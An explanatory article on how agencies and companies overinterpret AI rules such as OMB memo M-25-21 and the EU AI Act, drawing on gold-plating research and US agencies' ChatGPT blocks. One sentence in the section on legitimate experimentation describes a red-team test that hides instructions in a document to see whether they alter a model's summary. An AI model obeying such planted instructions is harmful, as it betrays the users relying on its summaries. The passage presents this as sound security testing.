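# How organizations overinterpret AI safety rules, and what that does to safety and experimentation

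## What it means to overinterpret an AI rule

Governments, regulators and company boards write general rules for using AI safely, and someone below them has to turn each rule into instructions for staff. Sometimes those instructions are stricter than the rule. For example, an agency required only to assess a tool's risks may forbid the tool, and the people who wanted to use it may be told that the law left no choice.

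Jennifer Pahlka, a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, gives a small but clear example of overinterpretation in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (2024). In 2023, as the first federal guidance on AI was going out, a policymaker in charge of a health-data analysis program told researchers that certain programs submitting data to the agency could not use "algorithms". An algorithm is any fixed procedure for computing something. Averaging blood-pressure readings and sorting patients by age both require one, so the instruction, taken literally, ruled out the analysis that the program existed to do. Pahlka suggests that the policymaker either did not know that algorithms are basic to all data analysis, or feared being unable to tell AI algorithms from others and so banned them all. She does not name the agency, and the error did not last. This is one anecdote from a critic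 of bureaucratic caution, so it does not show how often such errors happen.

A mandate is a rule that comes from above, whether a law, executive order, central memo or board policy. The implementing organization is the agency, company, hospital, school or university that must apply it. An internal rule is anything that organization sets for its own staff, such as a policy, a blocked website, a checklist, an approval step or, in this case, "no algorithms". The internal rule often comes from a mid-level official, someone between the people who issue the mandate and the people who do the work, such as a compliance officer, lawyer, security lead or program manager.

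Overinterpretation means treating a mandate as requiring more than its text and purpose require. One possible effect is chilling, in which people give up permitted activity because they fear breaking a rule or taking the blame. A researcher whose program could no longer submit its data was blocked. An example of chilling, by contrast, would be a researcher who heard about the ban and dropped a simple statistical model, unsure whether the ban covered it. That decision would probably go unrecorded.

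Even people who are on guard against overinterpretation can easily fall into it. Pahlka worried that President Biden's 2023 order on AI seemed to require the Postal Service to let people opt out of having a machine read the addresses on their envelopes, which machines have done since the 1960s. But the order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), called for mandatory safeguards on government uses of AI "that impact people's rights or safety", and listed particular safeguards to include "where appropriate". Sorting envelopes is hard to classify as a use that affects rights or safety.

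### Misreading a mandate, or restricting AI for another reason

An employee who cannot open a chatbot sees the same block whatever the reason for it. The health-data policymaker had misread the guidance, but another official might read a mandate correctly and still want a tighter limit. The main US mandate allows this. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, is the memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) that now governs how federal agencies use AI. It encourages agencies to develop their own practices beyond the required minimum. If a veterans' hospital made two clinicians check every AI-drafted note, knowing that OMB doesn't require it, the hospital would be making a choice that it should defend on the merits, not misreading the memo. But OMB also wants agencies' AI risk policies to contain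 "the minimum number of requirements necessary" for trustworthy use.

Other restrictions have little to do with the AI mandate. OMB's definition of the risks that M-25-21 covers leaves out risks to the privacy, security and confidentiality of the data that people type into a model. A security lead who blocks a public chatbot because staff might paste patient records into it is applying data-protection and security rules, which would bind the agency even without M-25-21. Officials can overinterpret rules like these too. For instance, the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record, though relying on its output in a decision may. An internal rule that staff must keep every prompt "because of records law" would go beyond that guidance.

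Overinterpreting an AI rule means misreading what somebody else requires. One practical test is to show the text to the official who imposed the restriction. An official who misread the mandate no longer has a reason for the restriction. One who chose to be stricter already knows what the text says and will argue about risk, and the security lead will point to a different document. Each case needs a different remedy. Motives can also be mixed. An official who wants a ban anyway has some incentive to say that the mandate compels it, since that ends the discussion. If an official learns of the misreading and keeps the restriction, it becomes a choice rather than an overinterpretation.

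It is also not always obvious who has misread a rule. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human-resources agency, wrote in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that agencies were being "overly cautious" about AI in hiring by treating any use of it as high-impact. The federal government defines high-impact AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights, access or safety. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM concluded that evaluating applicants with AI is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the result. It also reminded agencies that the high-impact label doesn't ban a use of AI but requires safeguards such as testing and an impact assessment.

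Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clarity but warned FedScoop that a tool that summarizes and recommends candidates can heavily influence who gets the job and still escape every safeguard. That would be underinterpretation, which means treating a mandate as requiring less than its text and purpose require. OPM has a stake in this because it is in charge of federal hiring policy and wants to shorten a process that takes 87 days on average. Its claim that the agencies were wrong is therefore evidence but doesn't settle the matter.

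### What counts as legitimate experimentation

Legitimate experimentation is any trial, evaluation or research use of AI that the mandate permits. In US agencies M-25-21 permits a good deal.

OMB exempts a pilot from the minimum safeguards for high-impact AI if the pilot is limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer certifies it and tracks it centrally, the people affected can opt in and out where possible, and the agency still applies the safeguards where practicable. A benefits office could, for example, use this exemption to test a tool that flags doubtful claims on one team's caseload for three months. A tool that only drafts routine letters would probably need no exemption, because the safeguards apply only to high-impact uses. An internal rule that requires the chief AI officer to certify every small trial therefore goes further than OMB requires.

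Evaluation means measuring how well a system works before relying on it. For example, an agency choosing between two translation services can send both the same few hundred documents and compare the results. OMB requires agencies to test high-impact uses before deployment. If an agency cannot inspect a vendor's model, it must test another way, such as by querying the service and observing the outputs. A rule that forbids staff from using a tool until someone approves it can therefore block the testing that approval depends on.

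M-25-21 does not cover basic or applied research unless the purpose is to develop a particular AI application for the agency's own use. The memo does not apply to a government epidemiologist who uses machine learning to study why patients return to hospital, but it does apply if the epidemiologist is building a tool to rank patients for the agency's clinics.

Security testing includes red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails. A team might hide instructions in a document and check whether they change a model's summary of it. OMB lists adversarial manipulation among the sources of AI risk, so a test like this directly serves the purpose of its memo, M-25-21. The testers still need any permission the agency's ordinary security rules require, because the memo does not replace those rules.

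### The US mandates

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. He gave OMB 150 days to write guidance for agencies, including minimum practices for uses of AI that affect rights or safety. In the same order, he discouraged agencies from "imposing broad general bans or blocks" on generative AI. They were instead to limit specific services based on specific risk assessments, and to give staff secure access at least for experimentation and low-risk routine tasks. An agency could still impose a general ban in 2024, but it could hardly cite the order as the reason.

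OMB's guidance, memo M-24-10, followed in March 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), which gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10 as necessary to fit the new policy of strengthening American "AI dominance". For about ten weeks, agencies had a memo whose underlying order had been revoked. On 3 April 2025 OMB rescinded M-24-10 and replaced it with M-25-21, which changed the tone more than the structure. The trade publication MeriTalk described the new policies as "largely pursuing the same goals", and M-25-21 still set a required minimum for risky uses, which it labeled high-impact.

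M-25-21 is still in force. Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to put the minimum practices in place for high-impact AI, and they must stop any high-impact use that does not comply. The memo covers AI that agencies develop, use or buy, including AI that others operate on their behalf, but not national security systems. It does not bind a private company with no federal work, even if the company cites it as the reason for an internal rule. An internal rule still based on Executive Order 14110 or M-24-10 is no longer mandated by either, though there may be other grounds for it.

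Two later documents may confuse readers. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, set contract terms for buying large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and lapses after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise. In September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Jennifer Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now, so the new name alone does not change which tools M-25-21 covers. Some agencies still used the old term in December, according to Lauren Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

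### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It prohibits a few practices, imposes duties on "high-risk" uses, and leaves most other systems alone or requires only transparency. The Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. A directive, by contrast, sets a result that each state must write into its own law, and ministries can add requirements when they do this.

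Because the AI Act applies directly, member states have less room to add their own rules, but they still have some. They may keep or pass laws that protect workers better against employers' use of AI, according to a list of national responsibilities in Kai Zenner's *The AI Act* (2024), and they may be stricter about identifying people from recorded biometric data. They also need national laws to name authorities and set penalties. Cullen International (2026), a regulatory research firm, surveyed 21 member states up to June and found that only Denmark, Finland, Italy and Slovenia had such a law in force. The firm has also found that nine European countries require more access to cable ducts than another EU regulation, the Gigabit Infrastructure Act, does.

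An amending regulation changed the AI Act's timetable when it entered into force in July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards companies need for compliance were late. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026.

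| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, governance, most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules; enforcement starts |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth prohibition, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; a transparency duty for some content generators already on the market |
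| 2 August 2027 | Each state should have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing new systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for standalone systems, such as those used in hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI built into regulated products |

In December 2026, an ordinary employer has fairly few duties in force under the EU AI Act. It must avoid the prohibited practices, which include emotion recognition at work, and take measures to support AI literacy among staff who use AI. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that the literacy duty still applies after the amendment. Suppose the employer tells its recruiters that the Act forbids software for sorting CVs. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists such software as high-risk, not prohibited, and the high-risk duties are a year away. The employer has overinterpreted the Act if it believes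 the software is illegal, but not if it chooses to hold off so that it is ready early.

### What to ask about an internal rule

Research on older kinds of rules can help in judging whether an organization has overinterpreted an AI rule. Studies of gold-plating, where a state adds requirements when it puts an EU law into national law or practice, can show how to compare two texts and find the additions. Work on defensive medicine, where a doctor chooses tests, treatments or refusals of care more to reduce legal risk than to help the patient, can show how to check whether caution that protects the professional also protects anyone else. Research on compliance culture, an organization's shared habits of following, documenting and enforcing rules, can show why the same mandate may lead to a light procedure in one organization and a ban in another.

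It is best to ask questions about a particular internal rule in a fixed order, because the starting point can bias the answers. People tend to find the rule excessive before reading the mandate if they start with a list of blocked projects, and to defend it if they start with a frightening incident.

1. What does the mandate require? This means the text in force now, with its definitions and exemptions.
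2. Where did strictness enter? Additions can raise density, the number of rules on top of the mandate, or restrictiveness, how tightly the added rules limit conduct. Ten new forms mostly do the former, and a single sentence banning a tool does the latter.
3. Why did the official add it: a misreading, a deliberate choice, or a separate ground such as data security?
4. What legitimate work did it stop, counting work that people gave up without asking?
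5. What did it do to risk? A ban may lower it, or may only cause displacement, where the risk moves to another place, tool or person. Unapproved AI use, in which staff turn to tools their employer has not authorized (often under the name "shadow AI"), is the obvious example.
6. What should change? The fault may lie in the internal rule or in a mandate so vague that careful people misread it, and sometimes the stricter rule deserves to stay.

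## Comparing the internal rule with the mandate, clause by clause

Anyone judging an internal rule has to know what the mandate requires and where the rule goes further. Lawyers who check how EU member states carry out directives use tables to answer the same two questions. *Moving beyond (non-)compliance* (Thomann and Zhelyazkova, 2017) draws on such tables, which national legal experts prepared for the European Commission. Each row lists a provision of a directive, the national measure that carries it out, and the expert's opinion on whether the two match. A compliance officer can draw up the same kind of table for an AI mandate and the internal rule that cites it.

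### Drawing up the table

The comparison starts with the mandate, with one clause in each row of a table. *Customizing Europe* (Thomann, 2015) argues for working issue by issue, because a single directive regulates several matters that affect different groups. AI policies also cover several matters. An agency's policy may be stricter than M-25-21 on chatbots and looser on benefit decisions, and an overall verdict would hide both differences.

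The comparison should record whether each clause is a requirement, a recommendation or an encouragement. OMB memo M-25-21 uses "must", "should" and "encouraged", sometimes in a single paragraph. Nearly all agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, and they should write a policy on generative AI. OMB also encourages them to keep the public inventory current between annual updates. The list of actions at the end of the memo doesn't preserve these differences. It presents the generative AI policy in the same form as the mandatory items, with a 270-day deadline, so an official who worked only from that list would think the policy was required.

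For high-impact AI, OMB requires a chance to appeal "when appropriate" and a fail-safe "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". An internal rule that copies these clauses without the qualifiers looks faithful but is stricter than the mandate.

Clauses that give permission are the easiest to leave out. M-25-21 exempts qualifying pilots from the minimum practices. It also lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a practice for a particular system, after a written finding that the practice would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. If the internal rule omits these exceptions, staff will probably assume they don't exist, which makes the rule stricter in practice than the mandate.

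The next column gives the internal rule as staff encounter it, which may be a paragraph of policy, a blocked website, a checkbox on a purchasing form or a lawyer's standing answer to a common question. If the written policy calls for a risk assessment but the lawyer always refuses, the refusal belongs in the table.

The last column marks the differences, and the reviewer has to look for them in both directions. *Transposition of EU legislation into national law* (2026), the European Commission's manual for national authorities, describes two checks on a country's measures. The completeness check is for finding obligations the country has left out, and the conformity check is for finding obligations it has carried out wrongly. An organization applying an AI mandate needs both checks. A "must" with an empty cell beside it is clearly underinterpretation. The reviewer should then go through the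 internal rule sentence by sentence and identify the clause each one comes from. A sentence with no clause behind it is an addition, unless it comes from another mandate, such as a privacy law, in which case it gets its own row that names the other mandate.

### Five forms of addition

*Gold-plating and double banking* (Voermans, 2008) traces a more detailed definition of gold-plating to a British government guide for officials. The *Davidson review* (Davidson, 2006), an inquiry into British practice, built on that definition, and Thomann and Zhelyazkova set it out as five forms. The right-hand column below gives an invented AI example of each.

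| Form of gold-plating | What it could look like in an AI rule |
|---|---|
| Extending the scope or adding to a requirement | The mandate calls for an impact assessment of high-impact AI; the internal rule calls for one before any AI tool goes into use |
| Substituting wider terms | The mandate's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules people wrote; the internal rule covers "automated tools", including spreadsheet macros |
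| Not using exemptions | The internal rule has no route for pilots |
| Adding sanctions, enforcement or a heavier burden of proof | The mandate's remedy for a non-compliant use is to stop it; the internal rule adds discipline for the employee, who must prove that the tool was harmless |
| Applying the rule early | A European employer applies the AI Act's high-risk duties to its recruiting software in 2026, a year ahead of the deadline |

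Voermans describes mundane cases. An EU regulation limited driving hours for vehicles over 3,500 kilograms, and the Netherlands applied the same limits to vehicles from 500 kilograms up. Britain declined to use an exemption for cheap motor warranties to avoid distorting the market, and Davidson received no complaints about that. Britain also extended rules meant for insurance intermediaries to insurers that sell directly to customers. The industry supported this at the time, but within a few years, by the time of Davidson's inquiry, it had withdrawn its support because it found the rules expensive and badly suited to direct sales.

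Another form of gold-plating, according to the UK government's *Gold-Plating Review* (2013), is keeping stricter national rules that predate the directive. American agencies should check for this form in particular. OMB gave them 270 days from April 2025 to revisit their policies on IT, data, cybersecurity and privacy and align them with M-25-21 where necessary. If a chatbot ban from 2023 was still in force after that deadline, the agency may have considered it and decided to keep it, or may never have reviewed it.

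### Density and restrictiveness

Marking a clause as an addition doesn't mean anyone did something wrong. An EU directive on vehicle inspections required a roadworthiness test every other year from a car's fourth year, and it allowed countries to test earlier or more often. Thomann and Zhelyazkova report 2006 figures showing that nine of 25 member states copied the rule literally. Fourteen required an earlier first test and ten required annual tests, so at least eight did both, and all of these additions complied with the directive.

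The example also shows why a reviewer needs more than one measure. A country that changes "every two years" to "every year" keeps the same number of rules but makes one stricter. Thomann and Zhelyazkova therefore score density, which falls when a country leaves rules out, separately from restrictiveness. A rule can become more restrictive by covering more people ("no contractors may use the chatbot"), more activities ("no use for drafting") or a longer period ("no use until next year's review").

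They applied the distinction in 27 countries to 31 directives, 21 on the environment and ten on asylum, immigration and related matters. They drew 894 observations on the environmental directives and 750 on the others from national experts' comments. Each observation pairs a provision with a country or region. They coded every added or omitted rule for density and scored restrictiveness as higher, lower or the same.

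The two measures had a correlation of 0.49 in the asylum and immigration directives but were almost uncorrelated in environmental law (−0.04). Adding rules to an environmental provision made it neither stricter nor looser in 44 percent of cases. Flanders, for instance, required the appointment of "information officers" for requests about environmental data, which did not necessarily change anyone's access to the data. Removing rules from environmental provisions made them stricter in 73 percent of cases. Hungary, for example, left out a temporary exemption from the nitrogen oxide limit for certain waste plants, so the limit applied to those plants at once.

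The changes also went in different directions. Countries made 74 percent of the asylum and immigration provisions less restrictive and 63 percent of the environmental ones more restrictive. Thomann and Zhelyazkova connect this to the directives, because many of the immigration provisions don't allow countries to lower the standards for migrants and refugees, while the environmental ones often let countries impose stricter conditions on products. M-25-21 doesn't favor one direction as clearly, since it encourages agencies to add practices but also directs them to keep requirements few.

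The length of an internal AI rule is a poor guide to how much it restricts. Requiring staff to log each chatbot license in a register adds text but hardly limits anybody, while the three-word rule "No generative AI" limits everyone. A list of twenty tasks that staff may do without asking adds a lot of text but loosens the policy if they previously had to ask each time. British officials did something like this with EU food safety rules, adding exemptions to keep them as liberal as possible. Critics who accused Britain of gold-plating had compared the number of words in British laws with the number in the directives. Voermans recounts that Davidson rejected this method because it does not show whether the extra words increase or reduce the burden.

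Thomann scores each dimension 0 for no change, 1 for a moderate change and 2 for an extensive one, then adds the two scores for a maximum of 4. For example, EU law limits farmers' use of antibiotics on livestock to what adequate treatment requires, and Austria set a specific limit of one month. This adds one rule and one restriction, so it scores 2. A reviewer of AI rules should probably keep the two scores separate, because a total of 2 could mean either a ban or a pair of new forms that don't stop anyone.

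### How common gold-plating is

Davidson found over-implementation less widespread in Britain than critics had claimed. His call for evidence brought 160 written responses. Voermans reports that most of these cases did not involve over-implementation, that many were complaints about EU law itself, and that the genuine ones usually had a good reason. A parallel Dutch inquiry, in which Voermans took part, began with 119 reports of suspected gold-plating. The economics ministry dismissed 42 immediately. Researchers studied the other 77 and found 18 clear cases and 11 debatable ones, so between 15 and 24 percent of the original reports held up.

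Both inquiries started from complaints, so they show how often accusations of gold-plating are right, but not how often ministries gold-plate. Businesses are unlikely to report additions they believe came from Brussels.

The UK government avoided this problem in 2013 by reviewing its own proposals. Of 88 proposals to implement EU measures over eighteen months, 12 kept existing British rules that were stricter than the EU minimum. Only one would have put a new burden on business beyond that minimum, and ministers refused it. But the government was judging whether it had kept its own promise to end gold-plating, and it looked only at new measures. It concluded that it should ask businesses for examples in existing law, where older additions would be.

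Others think gold-plating is common. Eckhardt's *Gold-Plating of EU Law*, a study for the think tank Centre for European Policy, calls it "still commonplace" despite repeated political promises to stop it, including in Germany. The OECD's *Securing impact through monitoring and implementation* (2025) concludes that the risk of gold-plating often goes unchecked when EU countries write directives into national law. This is evidence of weak controls, but not necessarily of many additions.

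The strongest official complaint about gold-plating came in April 2026, when the European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* described it as a significant barrier to the single market that raises costs and damages competitiveness even where it breaks no EU law. Its definition is also wider than older ones. Besides a wider scope, stricter rules and obligations beyond the EU act, it can include "more burdensome procedures than what is necessary". On this view, a ministry that adds no substantive requirements but makes applicants send the same document to three offices may be gold-plating. An internal AI rule that repeats OMB's requirements exactly but routes each one through four committees would fit the same description.

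The Commission's chapter on gold-plating gives no count of cases. Member states can already flag in a shared database where their national measures are stricter than EU law, but they don't use the option. In August the European Commission (2026) was still surveying governments about their experience of "both creating and avoiding" gold-plating. The Commission also has a reputational reason to find national governments at fault, since it complains that businesses blame the EU for burdens those governments chose. The complaint is fair, and something similar happens when staff blame OMB for a rule that their own legal department wrote.

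Thomann and Zhelyazkova found that countries added rules to 48 percent of the environmental provisions in their data and to 28 percent of the others. However, the sample includes only provisions where an expert had commented on how the national version differed, and the researchers warn that it is neither complete nor representative. It probably misses minor additions, because experts often didn't report them.

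Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Gold-plating is common if it means any departure from the text, but the British and Dutch inquiries found few new and unjustified burdens. Thomann, who cites case studies suggesting that Britain and the Netherlands rarely gold-plate environmental directives, prefers the term "customization" because it doesn't prejudge whether an addition is good or bad. Her approach suits a reviewer of AI rules, who can mark every addition in the table and judge its merits later. The Dutch figures also suggest that when a team complains that the AI policy goes beyond the law, the complaint may well be about the law itself.

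### A worked example: AI in federal hiring

OPM set out its full case against overcautious agencies in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), a memo that its director, Scott Kupor, sent to department heads on 27 August. The internal rule compared here, "any AI in hiring is high-impact", is a paraphrase. OPM learned in conversations with agencies that they were "defaulting to the view" that any such use fell under the high-impact standard, but the memo names no agency and quotes no written policy.

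Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when an agency relies on its output as "a principal basis" for deciding or doing something, and the effect is significant, material, binding or legal for at least one of six kinds of interest. These are:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
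- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including sensitive and classified information

The definition sets two conditions, one about the AI's role and one about the stakes. Rejecting an applicant easily meets the second, because access to employment is on the list. It is harder to determine whether the AI was a principal basis for the decision.

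M-25-21 then lists fifteen categories in which OMB presumes that AI is high-impact. One is determining the terms or conditions of federal employment, including pre-employment screening and hiring. The presumption applies only to AI "that serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action", and an agency can rebut it. An official who concludes that a use in a listed category doesn't meet the definition must notify the chief AI officer in writing. The chief AI officer must give that determination to OMB on request and can reverse it at any time. The agency must also publish a summary with the justification. According to a footnote, AI can be part of a process in one of these categories without being high-impact.

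Two passages could mislead a careful reader. The introduction to the list tells agencies to base final decisions on the definition "provided in Section 6", but Section 6 is the list itself, and the definition is in Section 5. Someone who followed the reference would find "hiring" among the presumed categories and might stop there. Another section describes risks that arise even when AI "merely informs" a decision. That passage is about risk in general, but an official could easily take it as a test of what is high-impact. There's no evidence that either passage caused the agencies' error.

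| Clause of M-25-21 | Force | "Any AI in hiring is high-impact" | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-impact AI is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Definition | Drops both conditions | Wider terms; more restrictive |
| AI that is a principal basis for hiring decisions is presumed high-impact | Presumption that an agency can rebut | Treats all hiring uses as high-impact, with no rebuttal | Wider scope; more restrictive |
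| An official who finds that a listed use falls outside the definition must notify the chief AI officer | Permission with a duty attached | Allows no such finding | Unused exemption; fewer rules, more restrictive |
| High-impact uses must follow seven minimum practices | Must | Applies all seven to every hiring use | Wider scope; more paperwork |
| Pilots are exempt, and the chief AI officer may waive a practice | May | Silent | Unclear until someone asks |
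| A use can be high-impact with or without human oversight | Clarification | Consistent | No addition |

Suppose an agency wants to use AI to analyze last year's completed hires and find out which steps took longest. Under the internal rule, it would first have to test the tool, write an impact assessment, get comments from an independent reviewer, and have someone sign to accept the risk. It would then have to monitor the tool, train the operators, provide human oversight, collect feedback and, where appropriate, offer an appeal to the people affected. There would be nothing to appeal, though, because no individual decision depends on the analysis.

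OPM considers four groups of uses generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements and related material, supporting the evaluation of applicants, checking files for gaps before a final offer, and analyzing aggregate hiring data. OPM adds in a footnote that agencies "taking a careful read" will notice that not every hiring use falls under the presumption.

The agencies were partly right, though. OPM agrees that the high-impact presumption applies to screening résumés, recommending candidates, and scoring or ranking them. To overcome it, an agency needs documented facts about how its own process works. So an agency that treats a new résumé-ranking tool as high-impact until someone has documented those facts is doing what M-25-21 requires. It would be wrong to extend that treatment to "any" AI, or to refuse to look at the documentation.

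Reviewers should keep M-25-21 in the left-hand column rather than replace it with the OPM memo. OPM describes its assessments as its own views, developed in consultation with OMB, and says that M-25-21 controls if the two conflict. It also says it doesn't intend to impose stricter requirements than OMB's. Even so, its memo seems to add a small one. OMB requires written notice to the chief AI officer only when an official decides that a use presumed to be high-impact isn't. OPM tells agencies to document that determination for all four groups, including the drafting of job announcements, which it says only "may" fall under the presumption. For a drafting tool outside the presumption, this is one more form than OMB asks for. It shows how easily a rule can grow, even in a memo written to stop others from adding to it. The extra form makes the rules denser but hardly restricts anything, and it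 has a benefit, since a written record lets someone check the reasoning later.

### Influence without a "principal basis"

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that influential hiring tools could escape the safeguards, and found OPM's treatment of applicant evaluation the most striking example. He told FedScoop that OPM's reasoning echoes that of several agencies in their latest AI inventories, which often concluded that a tool wasn't high-impact if it didn't directly make the decision. This complicates OPM's picture of overcautious agencies, because some were apparently reading "principal basis" in a way that let more tools avoid the high-impact label.

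The disagreement is over whether to ask what justified a decision or what caused it. OPM asks what justified it. Suppose an official has two hundred applications and an AI summary of each. One summary describes an applicant's management experience as "limited". The official opens the file, finds a short stint as a team leader, and writes a rejection that cites the file. The file does justify the decision, but the official might have read it differently if the summary had described the same stint as "early leadership experience". Anex-Ries worries about this kind of influence, which a test of justification can miss.

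OPM anticipates part of the problem. It says the test is "functional, not formal", and that human review doesn't by itself take a use out of the high-impact category. For screening and recommendations, the official has to read the whole application and not just the summary, justify the decision from the underlying record, and be able to reach the same result from the source documents. If officials in practice approve the AI's output without looking at the record, the use is high-impact whatever the written procedure. It is also high-impact if an official's written reasons merely restate the AI's. A score that no one can trace back to the adopted criteria and the applicant's own answers is probably high-impact too, even if a human certifies it. If a tool checks files before an offer, an official can't substitute the absence of a warning for the required certification.

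Some protections still apply when a use isn't high-impact. OPM requires agencies to check that the AI applies veterans' preference correctly, keep records that auditors can follow, and preserve a way for applicants to ask for reconsideration when the agency finds them ineligible. For screening tools, it also expects sampling to check that the output is accurate, especially for decisions that would remove someone from consideration. The minimum practices in M-25-21, such as the impact assessment and its independent reviewer, don't apply.

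These limits answer much of the objection on paper, but they depend on officials reading the applications and on the agency finding out when they don't. The requirement that an official "would reach the same result" without the AI is hard for anyone to verify, including the official. An agency could test it by giving a sample of applications to a second official who doesn't see the summaries and comparing the decisions, but OPM doesn't ask for this particular check. The limits also work against the memo's purpose of speeding up hiring, because the more carefully officials read each file, the less time the tool saves them. Large time savings on each application may be a sign that officials have stopped reading and that the use has become high-impact.

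OPM supplies a template for the written determination, with blanks for the facts of the workflow and boxes to tick for the result. The template is convenient, but an agency can fill it in without ever watching a reviewer at work. It does commit the agency to revisit the determination if audits show that the review isn't working as documented, but that safeguard depends largely on whether anyone carries out the audits.

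An agency persuaded by Anex-Ries could reasonably replace the blanket rule with a narrower one. It would apply the minimum practices to every tool that summarizes, scores or recommends individual applicants, whether or not the tool meets the definition, but not to drafting tools or aggregate statistics. M-25-21 allows this. The table would still list the rule as an addition because its scope is wider than OMB requires, but the agency would know it was going beyond the mandate and could explain why.

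### Where the analogy with directives breaks down

National governments mostly add to directives in the open. The additions appear in a published law, which the government must notify to the Commission, and an expert can find them years later by comparing the law with the directive. Voermans notes, however, that businesses suspected governments of adding requirements "wilfully or unconsciously", and that Italian governments are believed to attach controversial measures to directives to avoid parliamentary scrutiny. Even then, the additions are in writing, and someone with the authority to make law approved them.

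A mid-level official may add a rule without writing anything down. The policymaker who told researchers they couldn't use "algorithms" may well have thought that was what the federal guidance meant. If asked to list the office's additions to the mandate, such an official would honestly say there were none. A table based on the official's account will therefore miss additions that come from misreading. It's better to start by asking the people who do the work what they can't do and who told them so, then trace each answer back to a clause.

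An AI mandate can also pass through more levels than a directive does on its way into national law. OMB addresses a department, the department writes a policy, a bureau writes a procedure for the policy, and a security lead configures the network to fit the procedure. Each of them may compare their own rule only with the one above it and find that the two match. If the department replaced "high-impact AI" with "AI", everyone below can follow their instructions exactly and still enforce a rule that OMB never made. The left-hand column therefore has to hold the original mandate, and when the reviewer finds an addition, they should check each document in between to see where it first appears.

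## What organizations have done with AI mandates since 2023

Pahlka's story about the "algorithms" rule suggests that officials turn vague AI mandates into bans. Reporters obtained some of the memos from US agencies that blocked ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, and most of the agencies gave reasons. But most of these blocks can't be compared clause by clause with a mandate, because the officials had no AI mandate to misread.

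### The blocks on ChatGPT

In early May 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told its staff that it was blocking ChatGPT and similar sites while it assessed the legal, privacy and cybersecurity risks. On 9 June the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, blocked publicly available large language models from its network and devices. David Shive, the agency's chief information officer, set out the rule in a three-page letter that GSA chose not to publish but Federal News Network obtained. He allowed exceptions for job-related research, and for general questions or questions that used only public data. Anyone who wanted an exception had to fill in a form describing the intended use and acknowledge the rule against exposing internal data.

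Other agencies did much the same. The table draws on Federal News Network and two FedScoop articles, *How risky is ChatGPT?* and *More federal agencies join in temporarily blocking or banning ChatGPT*.

| Agency and date | Who decided | Stated reason | Rule or assessment cited | Ways around the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, May 2023 | Office of Mission Support | Legal, privacy and cybersecurity concerns | None | Exceptions for "compelling" uses |
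| GSA, June 2023 | Chief information officer | Exposure of non-public data | GSA's own IT rules | Exceptions for research and public data |
| Social Security, 2023 | Not named | None given | None | None given |
| Agriculture, October 2023 | Not named | "High" risk of ChatGPT | Its own risk assessment from March | A board that reviews proposed uses |
| Veterans Affairs, confirmed in early 2024 | Not named | Sensitive data in unapproved systems | Its existing data rule | Low-risk pilots |
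| Energy, confirmed in early 2024 | Chief information officer | A chance to remind users of existing policy | Its existing guidance | Exceptions and a testing sandbox |
| National Archives, May 2024 | Chief information security officer | Agency data entering ChatGPT's training data | None | Other chatbots under consideration |

None of these agencies is on record as citing an AI mandate. Most worried that staff would type confidential data into outside systems, and they would have worried about that without any AI policy. EPA and GSA acted months before Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and Agriculture issued its ban that October. FedScoop gives no start date for the blocks at Energy and Veterans Affairs. Only the National Archives is known to have acted after the order.

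The order gave agencies a reason to reopen these decisions. Biden discouraged broad bans and, according to the text in the Federal Register, addressed the data worry by encouraging agencies to train staff in protecting federal information and to negotiate suitable terms with vendors. He also wanted a framework for giving chatbots and coding tools priority in the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which checks the security of cloud services before agencies use them. An agency that still blocked every public chatbot in 2024 was, if anything, giving the order too little weight rather than overinterpreting it.

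The National Archives' block fits the order fairly well. Keith Day, the agency's chief information security officer, told staff that ChatGPT posed an "unacceptable risk" to agency data and that the agency would block it on all its desktops and laptops. Federal News Network reports that he singled out one service and said the agency was exploring Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini, which he said would keep federal data in a private repository. His evidence of risk was weaker than the specific assessments Biden had wanted, because he cited "various media reports" that personal and corporate data were turning up in AI services. He may have had a fuller analysis that he didn't circulate. OMB had issued memo M-24-10 in late March, about five weeks earlier, but Day didn't cite it among his reasons. By September the agency was reviewing its existing AI policy in response to the memo, its chief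 technology officer, Gulam Shakir, wrote in *NARA AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024).

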